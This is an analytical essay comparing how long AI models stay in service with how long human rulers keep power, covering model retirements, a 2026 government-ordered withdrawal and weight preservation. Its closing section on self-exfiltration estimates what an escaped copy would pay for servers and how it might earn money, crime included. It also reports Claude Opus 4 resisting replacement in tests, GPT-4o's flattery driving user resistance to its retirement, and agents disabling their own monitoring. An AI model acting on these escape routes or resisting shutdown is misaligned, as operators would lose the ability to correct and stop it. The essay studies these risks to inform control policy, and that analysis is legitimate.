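| GPT-4o (first version) | May 13, 2024 | Oct 23, 2026 | 29 |
| GPT-4o (second version) | Aug 6, 2024 | Jan 14, 2027 (planned) | 29 |
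| GPT-4o (third version) | Nov 20, 2024 | Jan 14, 2027 (planned) | 26 |
| o1 | Dec 17, 2024 | Oct 23, 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | Jan 14, 2027 (planned) | 21 |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | Apr 1, 2027 (planned) | 17 |

The dates in the model names only approximate the release dates. Claude Opus 3, for example, came out in March 2024, so the lifetimes in the table are probably a little too long.

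The 12 retired models lasted a median of 15 months. That underestimates the median for all 19, because longer-lived models are more likely to be still running and so missing from the count. The standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each running model as a survivor up to its present age and then drops it. This gives a median of 22 months, but the estimate is unstable with so few models. If OpenAI retires GPT-5 on December 11 as planned, that alone will lower it to 17 months. The median is also 17 months if all seven planned dates hold, so 17 seems the best figure to use. Anthropic's models last about 14 months by this count and OpenAI's about 22.

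In the two-site example, the invented rate of 0.5 switch-offs a year implies a median of ln(2)/0.5 = 1.39 years, also about 17 months. The guess was about right for the median but wrong about how retirements are spread over time. At a constant rate of 0.5, nearly 40% of models would be retired in their first year, but none of the 19 was. Fifteen are retired in their second year and four in their third. Anthropic now lists an earliest retirement date for each of its active models, generally a year after release.

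Models age by the engineers' definition, because their hazard rate rises steeply after the first year. Nothing in them wears out, but by then newer models need the same machines. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases.

A model starts to lose customers well before its operator retires it. Fable 5 was the newest model of its line for 12 weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and version 5.2 followed 10 weeks after that. The website endoflife.date, which tracks software releases, lists GPT-6.1 Sol as released on September 29, 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, seven weeks later. The older versions remain available, but customers who want the best model will switch to the newer ones.

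### Users bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some paying subscribers objected because, according to OpenAI (2026), they wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI restored their access. It announced a second withdrawal on January 29, 2026, and permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day.

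OpenAI says feedback from the protest also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls that let users adjust a model's warmth and enthusiasm. Some of what people liked about GPT-4o may therefore have survived in its successors.

GPT-4o remained available to software developers through a separate interface, OpenAI's API. OpenAI shut down the first of its three versions there in October 2026 and plans to shut down the other two in January 2027. After that, some developers may still be able to use a retired model by paying for dedicated machines. OpenAI's deprecation policy commits the company to giving customers notice, but not to keeping a retired model's weights.

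VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the movement to save GPT-4o was a sign of a problem: the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it influenced them to resist its retirement. This is hard to test, since people also complain when companies discontinue products that can't flatter them. But the effect would not require any intention on the model's part. Users defend a model that pleases them, which makes it harder to switch off. GPT-4o's defenders gained it six more months, though OpenAI alone made the decision both times.

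### Anthropic keeps the weights

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models and, from now on, of any model it uses heavily inside the company. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use, and keeps the transcript with the weights. It records the model's preferences but does not promise to act on them.

One reason for the policy is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it sometimes took harmful actions when it had no other way to prevent this. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less threatening if the company handles it differently. The other reasons are that some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might conceivably have interests of their own.

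Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole retirement process, but it is only partly retired. Paying subscribers can still choose it, and Anthropic gives developers access on request. After the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, and staff review and post its essays. Requests to Claude Sonnet 3.7, by contrast, return an error message, although its weights still exist.

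Anthropic could restore Sonnet 3.7 if it chose to and had free machines, so the model's retirement is reversible for as long as the company keeps its promise to preserve the weights. That promise is voluntary and lasts only as long as the company does. A buyer might not honor it, and a court or government could perhaps override it. The weights were also already the easiest part of the system to protect. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point, which would do more for their persistence, but it has not committed to doing so.

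### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had much stricter safeguards and was for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign person anywhere could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company disabled both models for everyone that night.

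The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt essentially all new releases.

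It isn't clear that the department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown calls two parts of the order novel. The order treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, which the department had not done before. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that customers' use of software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it might not already have had it. One Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

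Very few people had to agree to the order, and a single department stopped two models with one letter, without owning or entering any of the buildings they ran in. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it.

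Reversing the order took longer. On June 26, a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic added the stricter filter and said it would give the government earlier access to its most advanced models before release, along with staff and computing power for testing.

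The withdrawal lasted about 18 and a half days. One copy of a model on NVIDIA's cluster would take about 70 years to accumulate that much downtime from ordinary restarts. Those restarts affect one copy at a time, whereas the letter stopped all copies at once, making it a clear example of a common-cause failure.

Users regained access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the shutdown was reversible, but some of its effects may last longer. Bove mentions the risk to Anthropic's investors that the government could turn the company's models off again whenever it sees fit. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

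### Ability and willingness

Anthropic was technically able to switch Fable 5 off at any time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted the administration's requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. When a binding order arrived, the company complied within hours, though it called the order a misunderstanding. The order had changed the legal consequences of leaving the model on.

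Stopping a model can be very expensive. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that the order might deter investors, and that the company had filed for a stock market listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Few companies would accept such losses because of a vague suspicion.

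A rough calculation shows how this affects an operator's decision. Suppose that a shutdown would cost a company an amount C, that the model may cause harm with probability p, and that the harm would cost the company H. If the company considers only its own money, it stops the model when

pH > C.

With invented figures of $1 billion for C and $10 billion for H, the operator would act only if it thought harm was more than 10% likely. If most of the harm would fall on other people, H is smaller for the operator and the threshold is higher, which is a good reason for a government to have its own power to act. As more customers rely on a model, C rises and the operator needs stronger evidence before it will act.

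Notice periods show how much customers' reliance already restrains operators. Anthropic and OpenAI could each stop a model in minutes, but Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a retirement, and OpenAI promises six months for its main models. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI says it can move faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. It has become more cautious over time. In March 2023, it gave only three days' notice before ending its Codex programming models.

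Customers' reliance on a model protects it only if they have no alternative. When Fable 5 disappeared, Claude Opus 4.8 and competitors' models were still running. Four days later, Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) advised that "no company should be dependent upon any one model". This advice suits Microsoft's business, since it offers a choice of models in its own products, but it is still sensible. If customers follow it, stopping any one model will become less disruptive. Stopping all advanced models at once would still be very disruptive, because customers would have nothing to switch to.

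### Published weights cannot be recalled

These measures all depend on someone controlling the weights. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. They can later stop offering the model and delete their own copies, but they can't delete other people's. A government that wanted to remove every copy would have to find everyone who held one, including people abroad. The same problem would arise with copies that an AI had made of itself.

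One of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights. The Commerce Department's letter could remove Fable 5 from the market in an evening, but a similar letter could not have removed a model that people had already downloaded. Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict exports of software, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

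Suppose that n people hold a copy of the weights, that each independently deletes it at a rate λ, and that nobody makes new copies. The average time until the last copy is gone is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / λ.

If half of the holders delete their copies each year, λ is 0.69. A single copy then lasts 1.4 years on average, while the last of 1,000 copies lasts about 11 years. Each doubling of the number of holders adds about a year. In practice people also pass files on, so a popular model's weights could last much longer.

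When independent holders each have a copy of a model's weights, a decision by one holder doesn't affect the others. Extra data centers could not offer this protection in the two-site example because the same operator controlled every site. However, this protects only the weights. People have little reason to run an old model once better ones are available, so a published model could easily end up with thousands of stored copies and almost no users.

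### The case for a brake

Microsoft argues that people must always be able to stop a model, however useful it becomes. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The 37-page document aims to keep humans in meaningful control and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

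Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, extended the argument to companies that use other developers' models. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports seven rules for running AI inside a company. The rules treat a model like an employee with privileged access who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence, and require that an authorized person can always stop it mid-task. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), Nadella also said that companies should not simply rely on model makers' assurances.

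This would give customers some control, in addition to operators and governments. That control would be limited, since a customer who stops an agent ends that agent's work but does not affect the weights or anyone else's instances. But it would be easier to use than the operator's, because a company loses far less by pausing one task than by withdrawing a whole model. Microsoft sells software for monitoring and managing agents, so it would profit if other companies took the advice.

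Stopping a widely used model is costly, which strengthens Microsoft's case, because a company is more likely to stop one if it has planned for the interruption and has another model ready. The proposal makes it possible to stop a model but can't ensure that anyone will be willing to. It also relies on someone noticing in time that something is wrong, and some agents have weakened their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

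## Records of human leaders, and the comparison with an AI

Most human leaders lose their positions while still healthy. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset that records when and how the leaders of 188 countries gained and lost power from 1875 to 2004. The dataset lists whoever actually ruled, so Rafael Trujillo counts as the leader of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, although he was not formally president.

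The mean time in office is 1,523 days, or a little over four years, but the median is 729 days, or about two years, because a few very long reigns pull the mean up. One leader in twenty lasts less than three weeks, and one in twenty lasts more than 16 years.

| How the time in office ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exit, such as an election defeat, a term limit or voluntary retirement | 1,955 | 64.6% |
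| Irregular exit, such as a coup, a revolt or an assassination | 577 | 19.1% |
| Natural death | 184 | 6.1% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 2.4% |
| Retirement because of ill health | 60 | 2.0% |
| Suicide | 5 | 0.2% |
| Unknown | 3 | 0.1% |
| Still in office when the data end | 169 | 5.6% |

Natural death and ill health together account for only about 8% of the total. The 3,025 periods in office add up to roughly 12,600 years, so leaders lost office at a rate of about 23% a year, and death and ill health accounted for about two percentage points of that. If no leader had died naturally or retired because of ill health, and the other risks had stayed the same, leaders would have lasted about five months longer on average.

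That average mixes prime ministers, most of whom leave office long before age becomes a problem, with dictators, who may have no reason to leave except age.

### Who removes autocrats

Most autocrats who lose power unconstitutionally are removed by regime insiders, meaning people from their inner circle, government or security forces. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counts 303 unconstitutional exits between 1946 and 2008 in which the cause is clear. Insiders were responsible for 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32 rulers, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out natural deaths and constitutional exits, so insiders were responsible for a smaller share of all exits.

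Svolik's explanation is that dictators rarely control enough resources to rule alone, so they share power with allies, who can use it against them. If a ruler tries to take more than an agreed share, the allies' only effective defense is the threat to rebel. They sometimes hesitate because a rebellion might fail. A ruler who gets away with several power grabs can leave the allies too weak to rebel. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats, and they include Stalin and Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century.

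*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs. Among those who had ruled for 20 years or more, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%. Revolts removed 24% and coups 10%. The share who died in office was 40% among those who had also concentrated power in their own hands, and 50% among such rulers aged 65 or over. Soviet leaders followed the same pattern. Insiders removed Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine, while Brezhnev died in office after 18 years and Stalin after 26.

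On the politics site Good Authority, the same two political scientists report that the 79 autocrats who died in office from 1946 to 2012 had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. Part of that gap exists because a longer reign gives a ruler more time to die in office. Still, although aging ends few reigns overall, it is the main reason the longest ones end.

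### Illness costs a ruler supporters

Aging can also remove a ruler indirectly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018) that supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, which a dead leader can't provide.

Suppose that a ruler needs W supporters and could choose them from a pool of S people. A challenger who takes over will probably reshuffle the supporters, and keeps any one of them with probability W/S. An established ruler keeps them all, but lives through the next period only with probability h. If the ruler dies, the successor reshuffles too. By staying loyal, a supporter therefore improves the chance of keeping a place by

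h + (1 − h)(W/S) − W/S = h(1 − W/S).

If a ruler needs 100 supporters from a pool of 10,000, loyalty to a healthy ruler raises a supporter's chance of a place in the winning coalition by 99 percentage points. If the ruler has an even chance of dying, the gain falls to about 50 points, even though the ruler may still be running the country competently. In a democracy, the number of supporters needed (W) is a large share of the pool (S), so loyalty is worth less even when the ruler is healthy.

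To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to identify former leaders' causes of death. They separated chronic illnesses such as cancer, which close advisers would probably have noticed, from sudden ones. In the last year of life, leaders with a chronic illness were nearly four times as likely as healthy leaders to lose office to domestic opponents, and those who died of other natural causes were about 2.5 times as likely. Deaths in office do not count as removals in these figures.

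Economic growth rose, on average, as chronically ill leaders approached death, which suggests that they were not losing office because they governed badly. The theory predicts this rise, because a sick ruler has to spend more to keep people loyal. However, researchers cannot tell from an obituary what supporters knew at the time, and the effect of chronic illness on coups and revolts alone narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If the finding is right, the 8% of exits from death and ill health understates the effect of aging, since some coups and election defeats happened partly because the leader was visibly dying.

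### How long would a dictator who did not age rule?

Anders Sandberg has tried to estimate the whole effect of aging on how long dictators rule. In the interview *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he explains that the dictators in his data ruled for about 12 years or more on average, and that without aging they would have ruled for four years longer.

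He used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard statistical method for studying how long things last. It splits a leader's hazard rate into two parts:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(βx).

The baseline λ₀(t) depends only on how long the leader has been in office. The second part raises or lowers it according to a characteristic x, such as the leader's age, and the data determine the coefficient β. Time in office and age normally increase together, but leaders take power at different ages, so the model can separate their effects. Holding age fixed while t increases can represent a ruler who doesn't age.

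If the hazard rate were constant, an average reign of 12 years would correspond to a rate of 8.3% a year, and 16 years to 6.25%. By this rough measure, aging accounts for about a quarter of the risk. Sandberg attributes most of the rest to the people around the dictator, who want the job themselves. He finds that the hazard rate starts high, falls as the ruler eliminates competitors, and then slowly rises, partly because of age.

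A Cox model assumes that leaders of every type share the same baseline pattern over time. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reject that assumption for comparisons between democracies and autocracies, and use a model in which the hazard rate is proportional to

t^(p − 1).

For leaders who depend on very many supporters, p is close to 1, so the risk of removal stays about the same from year to year. For those who depend on very few, p is about one half, and the risk after nine years in office is a third of the risk after one. This problem probably affects Sandberg's estimate less, if he fitted the model to dictators alone. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also ran Cox models as a check and got similar results for health.

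The economist Bryan Caplan thinks aging matters far more, at least for some rulers. He gave an 80% chance, with no data behind it, that Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018 if his hopes of immortality had come true. Stalin died in 1953, so this implies a hazard rate of about 0.3% a year. At Sandberg's average of 6.25%, the chance would be about 2%, but that rate is probably much too high for Stalin, an established autocrat whose allies no longer threatened him.

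In a post against immortality on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring, because the danger comes from the rare dictator who lasts rather than from the average one. Owen suggested that perhaps 2% of dictators could work out how to hold a country for more than 1,000 years, and doubted that the data are rich enough to show this.

That doubt seems justified. If 2% of dictators ruled for 1,000 years, they would add 20 years to the average reign, five times Sandberg's whole effect. In a sample the size of Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's, 2% would be about four people. All of them would have died or lost power within a normal lifetime, so no statistical analysis could separate them from the others. One commenter replied that an end to aging would also keep a dictator's many capable opponents alive, which might matter more, but no data bear directly on that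 either.

People already live longer than they used to, which provides a partial test. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives and a lower risk of removal each explain part of the increase. Regular elections seem to have kept longer lives from raising the average age of democratic leaders.

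An AI that doesn't age therefore avoids a risk that is small for most leaders but large for the most entrenched ones. How much it gains from this depends on whether it could become entrenched.

### Risk by risk

The table pairs each threat to a human leader with the nearest threat to an AI.

| Risk to a leader, and to an AI | Human leader | An instance | The weights | The AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
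| Aging, and chip wear | Certain to end the reign eventually | Stops, and another can start elsewhere | Survive if someone copies them to new disks | Survives while someone replaces the chips |
| Accident, and outage | Rare, and may be fatal | Stops | Survive if another site has a copy | Usually survives a short outage |
| Assassination, and physical attack | Rare, and final | Stops if it is at the site | Survive unless attackers reach every copy | May shrink if chips are scarce |
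| Removal by allies, and shutdown by the operator | The main cause of unconstitutional exits for autocrats | Stops, along with every other instance | Survive unless the operator deletes them | Lost at once, and perhaps for good |
| Succession, and restart from saved weights | Someone else rules | A new instance replaces it | Unchanged | Returns only if users and the operator want it |

The AI has a clear advantage in the first row as long as someone keeps replacing worn chips, because no ruler can move to a new body.

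Accidents kill few leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found 26 accidental deaths among 1,048 leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it. Outages are far more common for an AI than fatal accidents are for leaders, but they do much less harm.

Lone assassins also rarely end a leader's rule. In the Archigos records that give details, assassins without organized support ended 24 of 2,877 periods in office, or 0.8%. An attack on a data center is much less final than an assassination, because a company with enough money can build elsewhere. Haranas reports that Amazon, whose Gulf sites Iranian drones hit in March, committed $220 billion to new infrastructure in 2026 alone.

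In the last two rows, the answer depends heavily on the layer. An instance is much more fragile than any ruler, though losing one usually matters little. The weights are much more durable, and no recorded accident has come close to destroying every copy of a major model.

The models that Anthropic and OpenAI have retired or scheduled for retirement have a median service life of about 17 months, compared with 24 months for leaders in the Archigos dataset. The difference is much larger among the longest-serving. None of these models will have served for more than about 30 months, while one leader in twenty stays in office for more than 16 years.

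The risk of losing power also falls for dictators who survive the first few years, because they have used that time to get rid of rivals and choose loyal allies. In contrast, a model is more likely to be retired after its first year, because its operator is building replacements. However, these models are commercial products, and none has governed anything. Their short service lives show how companies treat a tool they can easily improve on, and an AI with a ruler's powers might fare quite differently.

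### Succession and restart

A regime usually survives its dictator's death. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of the 79 cases of death in office, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. Human institutions can therefore survive the loss of a leader, but they can't bring the same leader back, as an operator can with a saved model, and a successor may want different things.

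Choosing a successor is also dangerous for a ruler, but so is not choosing one, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) argue in *Delivering Stability*. If there is no heir, supporters can't count on any reward after the ruler's death and may decide to act against him before he dies. An heir gives them someone to rally around, but also has a motive to take the throne early. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because a son is usually young enough to wait. Among 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800, fewer lost their thrones by force in states that used primogeniture than in states that elected kings or passed the crown to the late king's brother.

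Saved weights would solve this problem even better. Supporters who knew that an AI could return after any failure would have no reason to desert it when one seemed likely, and the stored copy could not plot against the running one. But AI companies currently publish retirement dates months in advance, whereas rulers hide their illnesses. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's terms, everyone knows the date on which h will fall to zero, so customers have good reason to move to another model before then.

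### One switch or many conspirators

The best argument that an AI is more fragile than a ruler is that fewer people have to act to stop it. An operator can stop a model lawfully and at once, while removing a dictator usually requires many people to act together without knowing whom they can trust.

Suppose that an insider gains G from a successful coup and loses L from a failed one. Joining makes sense only if the chance of success, p, satisfies

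p > L / (G + L).

If failure would be four times as bad for an insider as success would be good, the insider needs to be more than 80% sure that the coup will succeed before joining. But the chance of success depends on how many others join, and they're waiting for the same assurance. Asking them is dangerous, since any of them could report the plot. Even a successful coup may not make the insider safe, because the winner is likely to dispose of competitors, as Kokkonen and Sundell point out. A ruler can therefore stay in power even when most of the inner circle would prefer someone else.

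The ruler also has strong reasons to resist removal. In Archigos, only 19% of leaders who lost office irregularly escaped punishment over the following year. About 43% went into exile, 18% went to prison and 20% died at the hands of others. Among leaders who left in the regular way, 93% went unpunished.

An operator retiring a model faces none of this. Its order takes effect whether or not anyone else agrees, and nobody risks execution for giving it. When the US government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, one department sent a letter and the operator complied the same evening.

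The argument is weaker when an AI is compared with an elected leader, who can also lose office lawfully and quickly. Most exits in Archigos are of this regular kind. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie, who found that about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get around the limit, and about half of those succeeded. An AI can't ignore a shutdown while its operator controls the machines, whereas a president can ignore a term limit if the courts and the army go along with it.

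The number of operators also matters. If several independent companies each held a model's weights and earned money from it, anyone who wanted to stop it everywhere would have to persuade all of them, and each might hesitate to give up its customers while the others carried on. Removing the AI would then be a coordination problem, as a coup is, but a much safer one for the people involved.

### What restarting and copying are worth

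The best counterargument is that an AI can come back after being shut down. Some deposed leaders also return, and the Archigos dataset records each leader's previous periods in office. But a deposed leader has to stay alive and keep a following to return, and many don't survive, whereas an AI's weights can stay in storage until they are run again.

The operator that switched the model off usually also decides whether to restart it, though, and a restart does not restore the model's position. Being easy to restart may even make an AI more likely to be shut down. Conspirators hesitate partly because they can't undo a coup, whereas an operator risks much less by stopping a model it can restart later.

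Running in many places protects an AI from accidents and attacks, but not from its operator. Accidents and assassinations are only a small part of the danger to human leaders.

Copying might matter more as a way to avoid relying on subordinates. A dictator has to give power to generals and ministers, who may turn on their ruler. An AI could in principle give those jobs to its own instances. If they stayed loyal to a common goal, this would remove the threat behind two-thirds of the unconstitutional exits in Svolik's data. But the instances would all share any flaw that an opponent discovered, and they would have to control the machines they ran on, which today's instances do not.

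### Dependence and lasting power

Relying on people for chips, power and repairs does not necessarily make an AI fragile. Every ruler relies on other people for food, protection and obedience. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, he had trained as an eye doctor and, according to Svolik, did not control enough resources to govern alone. His father had assembled old comrades, businessmen and party officials to support him. Castro held power for half a century and needed farmers, guards and soldiers throughout.

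Dependence on other people threatens a ruler when those people can act together and expect to do better under someone else. Dictators last by keeping their allies from organizing and by giving them privileges that a successor would probably take away.

A present-day AI is in a much weaker position than a dictator to secure the loyalty of the people it depends on. A general who owes everything to one ruler may lose it all under the next, but the technicians who look after a model's servers will keep their jobs when the company replaces it with a newer one. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's formula, their chance of keeping a place under the challenger is close to 1, so they gain almost nothing from loyalty to the current model. The operator often earns more from the new model than from the old one.

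How long a leader or an AI persists also depends on whether there are alternatives. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz consider the lack of any alternative to Vladimir Putin perhaps the most important factor in his hold on power. He had spent 22 years preventing any rival from emerging. Customers of an AI company, by contrast, can usually choose among several comparable models, often from the same company.

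Neither of these conditions is permanent. If a company's income or a group of officials' careers came to depend on one model that nobody could replace, the company or officials would have the same reasons to protect it that a dictator's allies have. The AI could then keep its position for a long time, even though it would still need people to supply electricity, make repairs and run its servers.

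## Threat analyses: an AI running outside its operator's control

An operator can stop a model at will only while the model runs on machines the operator controls. Some researchers worry that an AI could copy its own weights to machines its operator does not control, which they call self-exfiltration.

In a 2023 post excerpted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's own servers. Once the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer may still own it legally but has to ask the people in charge of those servers to stop it, and they may refuse or never answer. Leike also thought that nobody could reverse an escape, because weights are easy to copy and it is hard to find every copy.

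### What an escape would change

An AI that self-exfiltrates no longer depends on its original operator's decision to keep it running. That is a big change, since switch-off decisions cut the AI's mean survival time in the two-site example from 96 years to two. But an escaped copy still needs working chips, electricity, cooling, a network connection and people to do repairs. It also needs a host willing to run it and money to pay that host.

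*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power systems. It could survive in one region with only some of these. A copy on a rented server would not need its own robots or factories as long as the host's staff replaced broken parts.

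An escaped copy would also lose nearly all of its position, much like a deposed ruler in hiding. The operator would keep the customers, contracts and accounts, and would probably continue running the original model.

If a host knew what it was running and wanted to keep it, the AI would have a new operator. That operator could switch it off, sell it or use its machines for something else. Leike pointed out that criminals might steal an escaped model, or its paying customers might misuse it.

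### What one copy costs to run

The rent for one copy depends on how much chip memory the model fills. A model with a trillion weights, stored in a compressed form at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight GPUs of 80 gigabytes each has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 140 for working state. At $2 per GPU-hour, the server costs

8 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $140,000 a year.

That price is out of date. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, at $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, and that of the newer B200 at $9.52. Models have also grown. The Meta model in which engineers found corrupted weights has 2 trillion weights. The table shows how these changes affect the cost, assuming a B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory.

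| Model | Hardware for one copy | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 8 H100s | $2.00 | $140,000 |
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 8 H100s | $2.95 | $207,000 |
| 2 trillion weights, half a byte each | 16 H100s | $2.95 | $413,000 |
| 2 trillion weights, half a byte each | 8 B200s | $9.52 | $667,000 |
| 2 trillion weights, two bytes each | 56 H100s | $2.95 | $1.4 million |

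The last row is for an uncompressed model. Compression cuts the cost by more than two-thirds, though it can make a model somewhat less accurate. The B200s cost more than the H100s in the row above, but they are much faster, so they may still do more work per dollar.

These prices are unstable. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Over a year, the same server would cost $192,000 at the first price and $247,000 at the second. The price of the H200, another NVIDIA chip, rose by nearly 15% in the last week of November. Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. An AI company can absorb a price rise or sign a long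 contract, but a copy that earned barely enough to cover its bills could lose its machines within weeks.

### Whether a copy could pay its way

At $2.95 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server costs $23.60 an hour, day and night. One copy of a model running on it can handle many requests at once. If it worked on 20 paid tasks at a time, each would have to bring in only about $1.20 an hour to cover the server, which seems feasible for a model that can write software.

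An escaped copy that sold its work would have to compete with the company it escaped from. The company can offer the same model, or a newer one, with a contract and customer support, and it probably pays less for computing because it buys in bulk. Other companies sell similar models. This competition tends to push prices down toward the cost of computing, so an escaped copy might make little or no profit from honest work.

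Leike thought an escaped model might find an economic niche that covered its cloud bills, such as crime. Through crime, the model would avoid competing with AI companies, but it would also give banks, hosting companies and the police a reason to look for the culprit. Nobody has good data on how much an AI could earn this way after losses and confiscations.

In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes saw no decisive barrier to a population of rogue AIs growing until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Hosting costs make the lower end of that range much more plausible than the upper end.

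Suppose each copy of the trillion-weight model does the work of ten people. The work of a thousand people then takes 100 copies, at about $21 million a year, a large but not absurd amount to earn covertly. The work of a million people takes 100,000 copies, at about $21 billion a year. Those copies would need 800,000 GPUs and roughly a gigawatt of power, about as much as all the computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site.

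The 100 copies, by contrast, would use about a thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity. If each copy could do more than ten people's work, the larger population would need less capacity, but the comparison with AI companies would not change, because their own copies of the model would be just as productive and far more numerous.

### Falling behind newer models

Leike also expected an escaped model's abilities to become outdated and its influence to shrink, because it would be unlikely to keep up with the companies that build new models. Keeping up would take a very large number of GPUs and world-class skill in machine learning. Even if the escaped model had the skill, the original developer could use the same model to improve its own systems, with more hardware.

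Leike's point about skill is weaker than it was in 2023, since models have become much better at technical work. His point about hardware still seems right. Meta reports that its largest Llama 3 model took about 30.8 million GPU-hours to train. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, renting that much computing time would cost about $91 million, enough to keep about 440 copies of the trillion-weight model running for a year. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the resulting model would be far behind today's best.

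A training run would also put the AI's resources in one place, because its GPUs need fast connections to each other. Scattered servers can each run a copy of a finished model, but they can't easily train a new one together. An escaped AI would therefore have to give up much of the protection of being scattered in order to catch up.

It could instead adjust its existing weights with a little more training, which takes far less compute. Leike doubted that an escaped model would know how to make itself much smarter this way. It would also have to make sure that the improved version still had the same goals, a problem that human developers have not solved.

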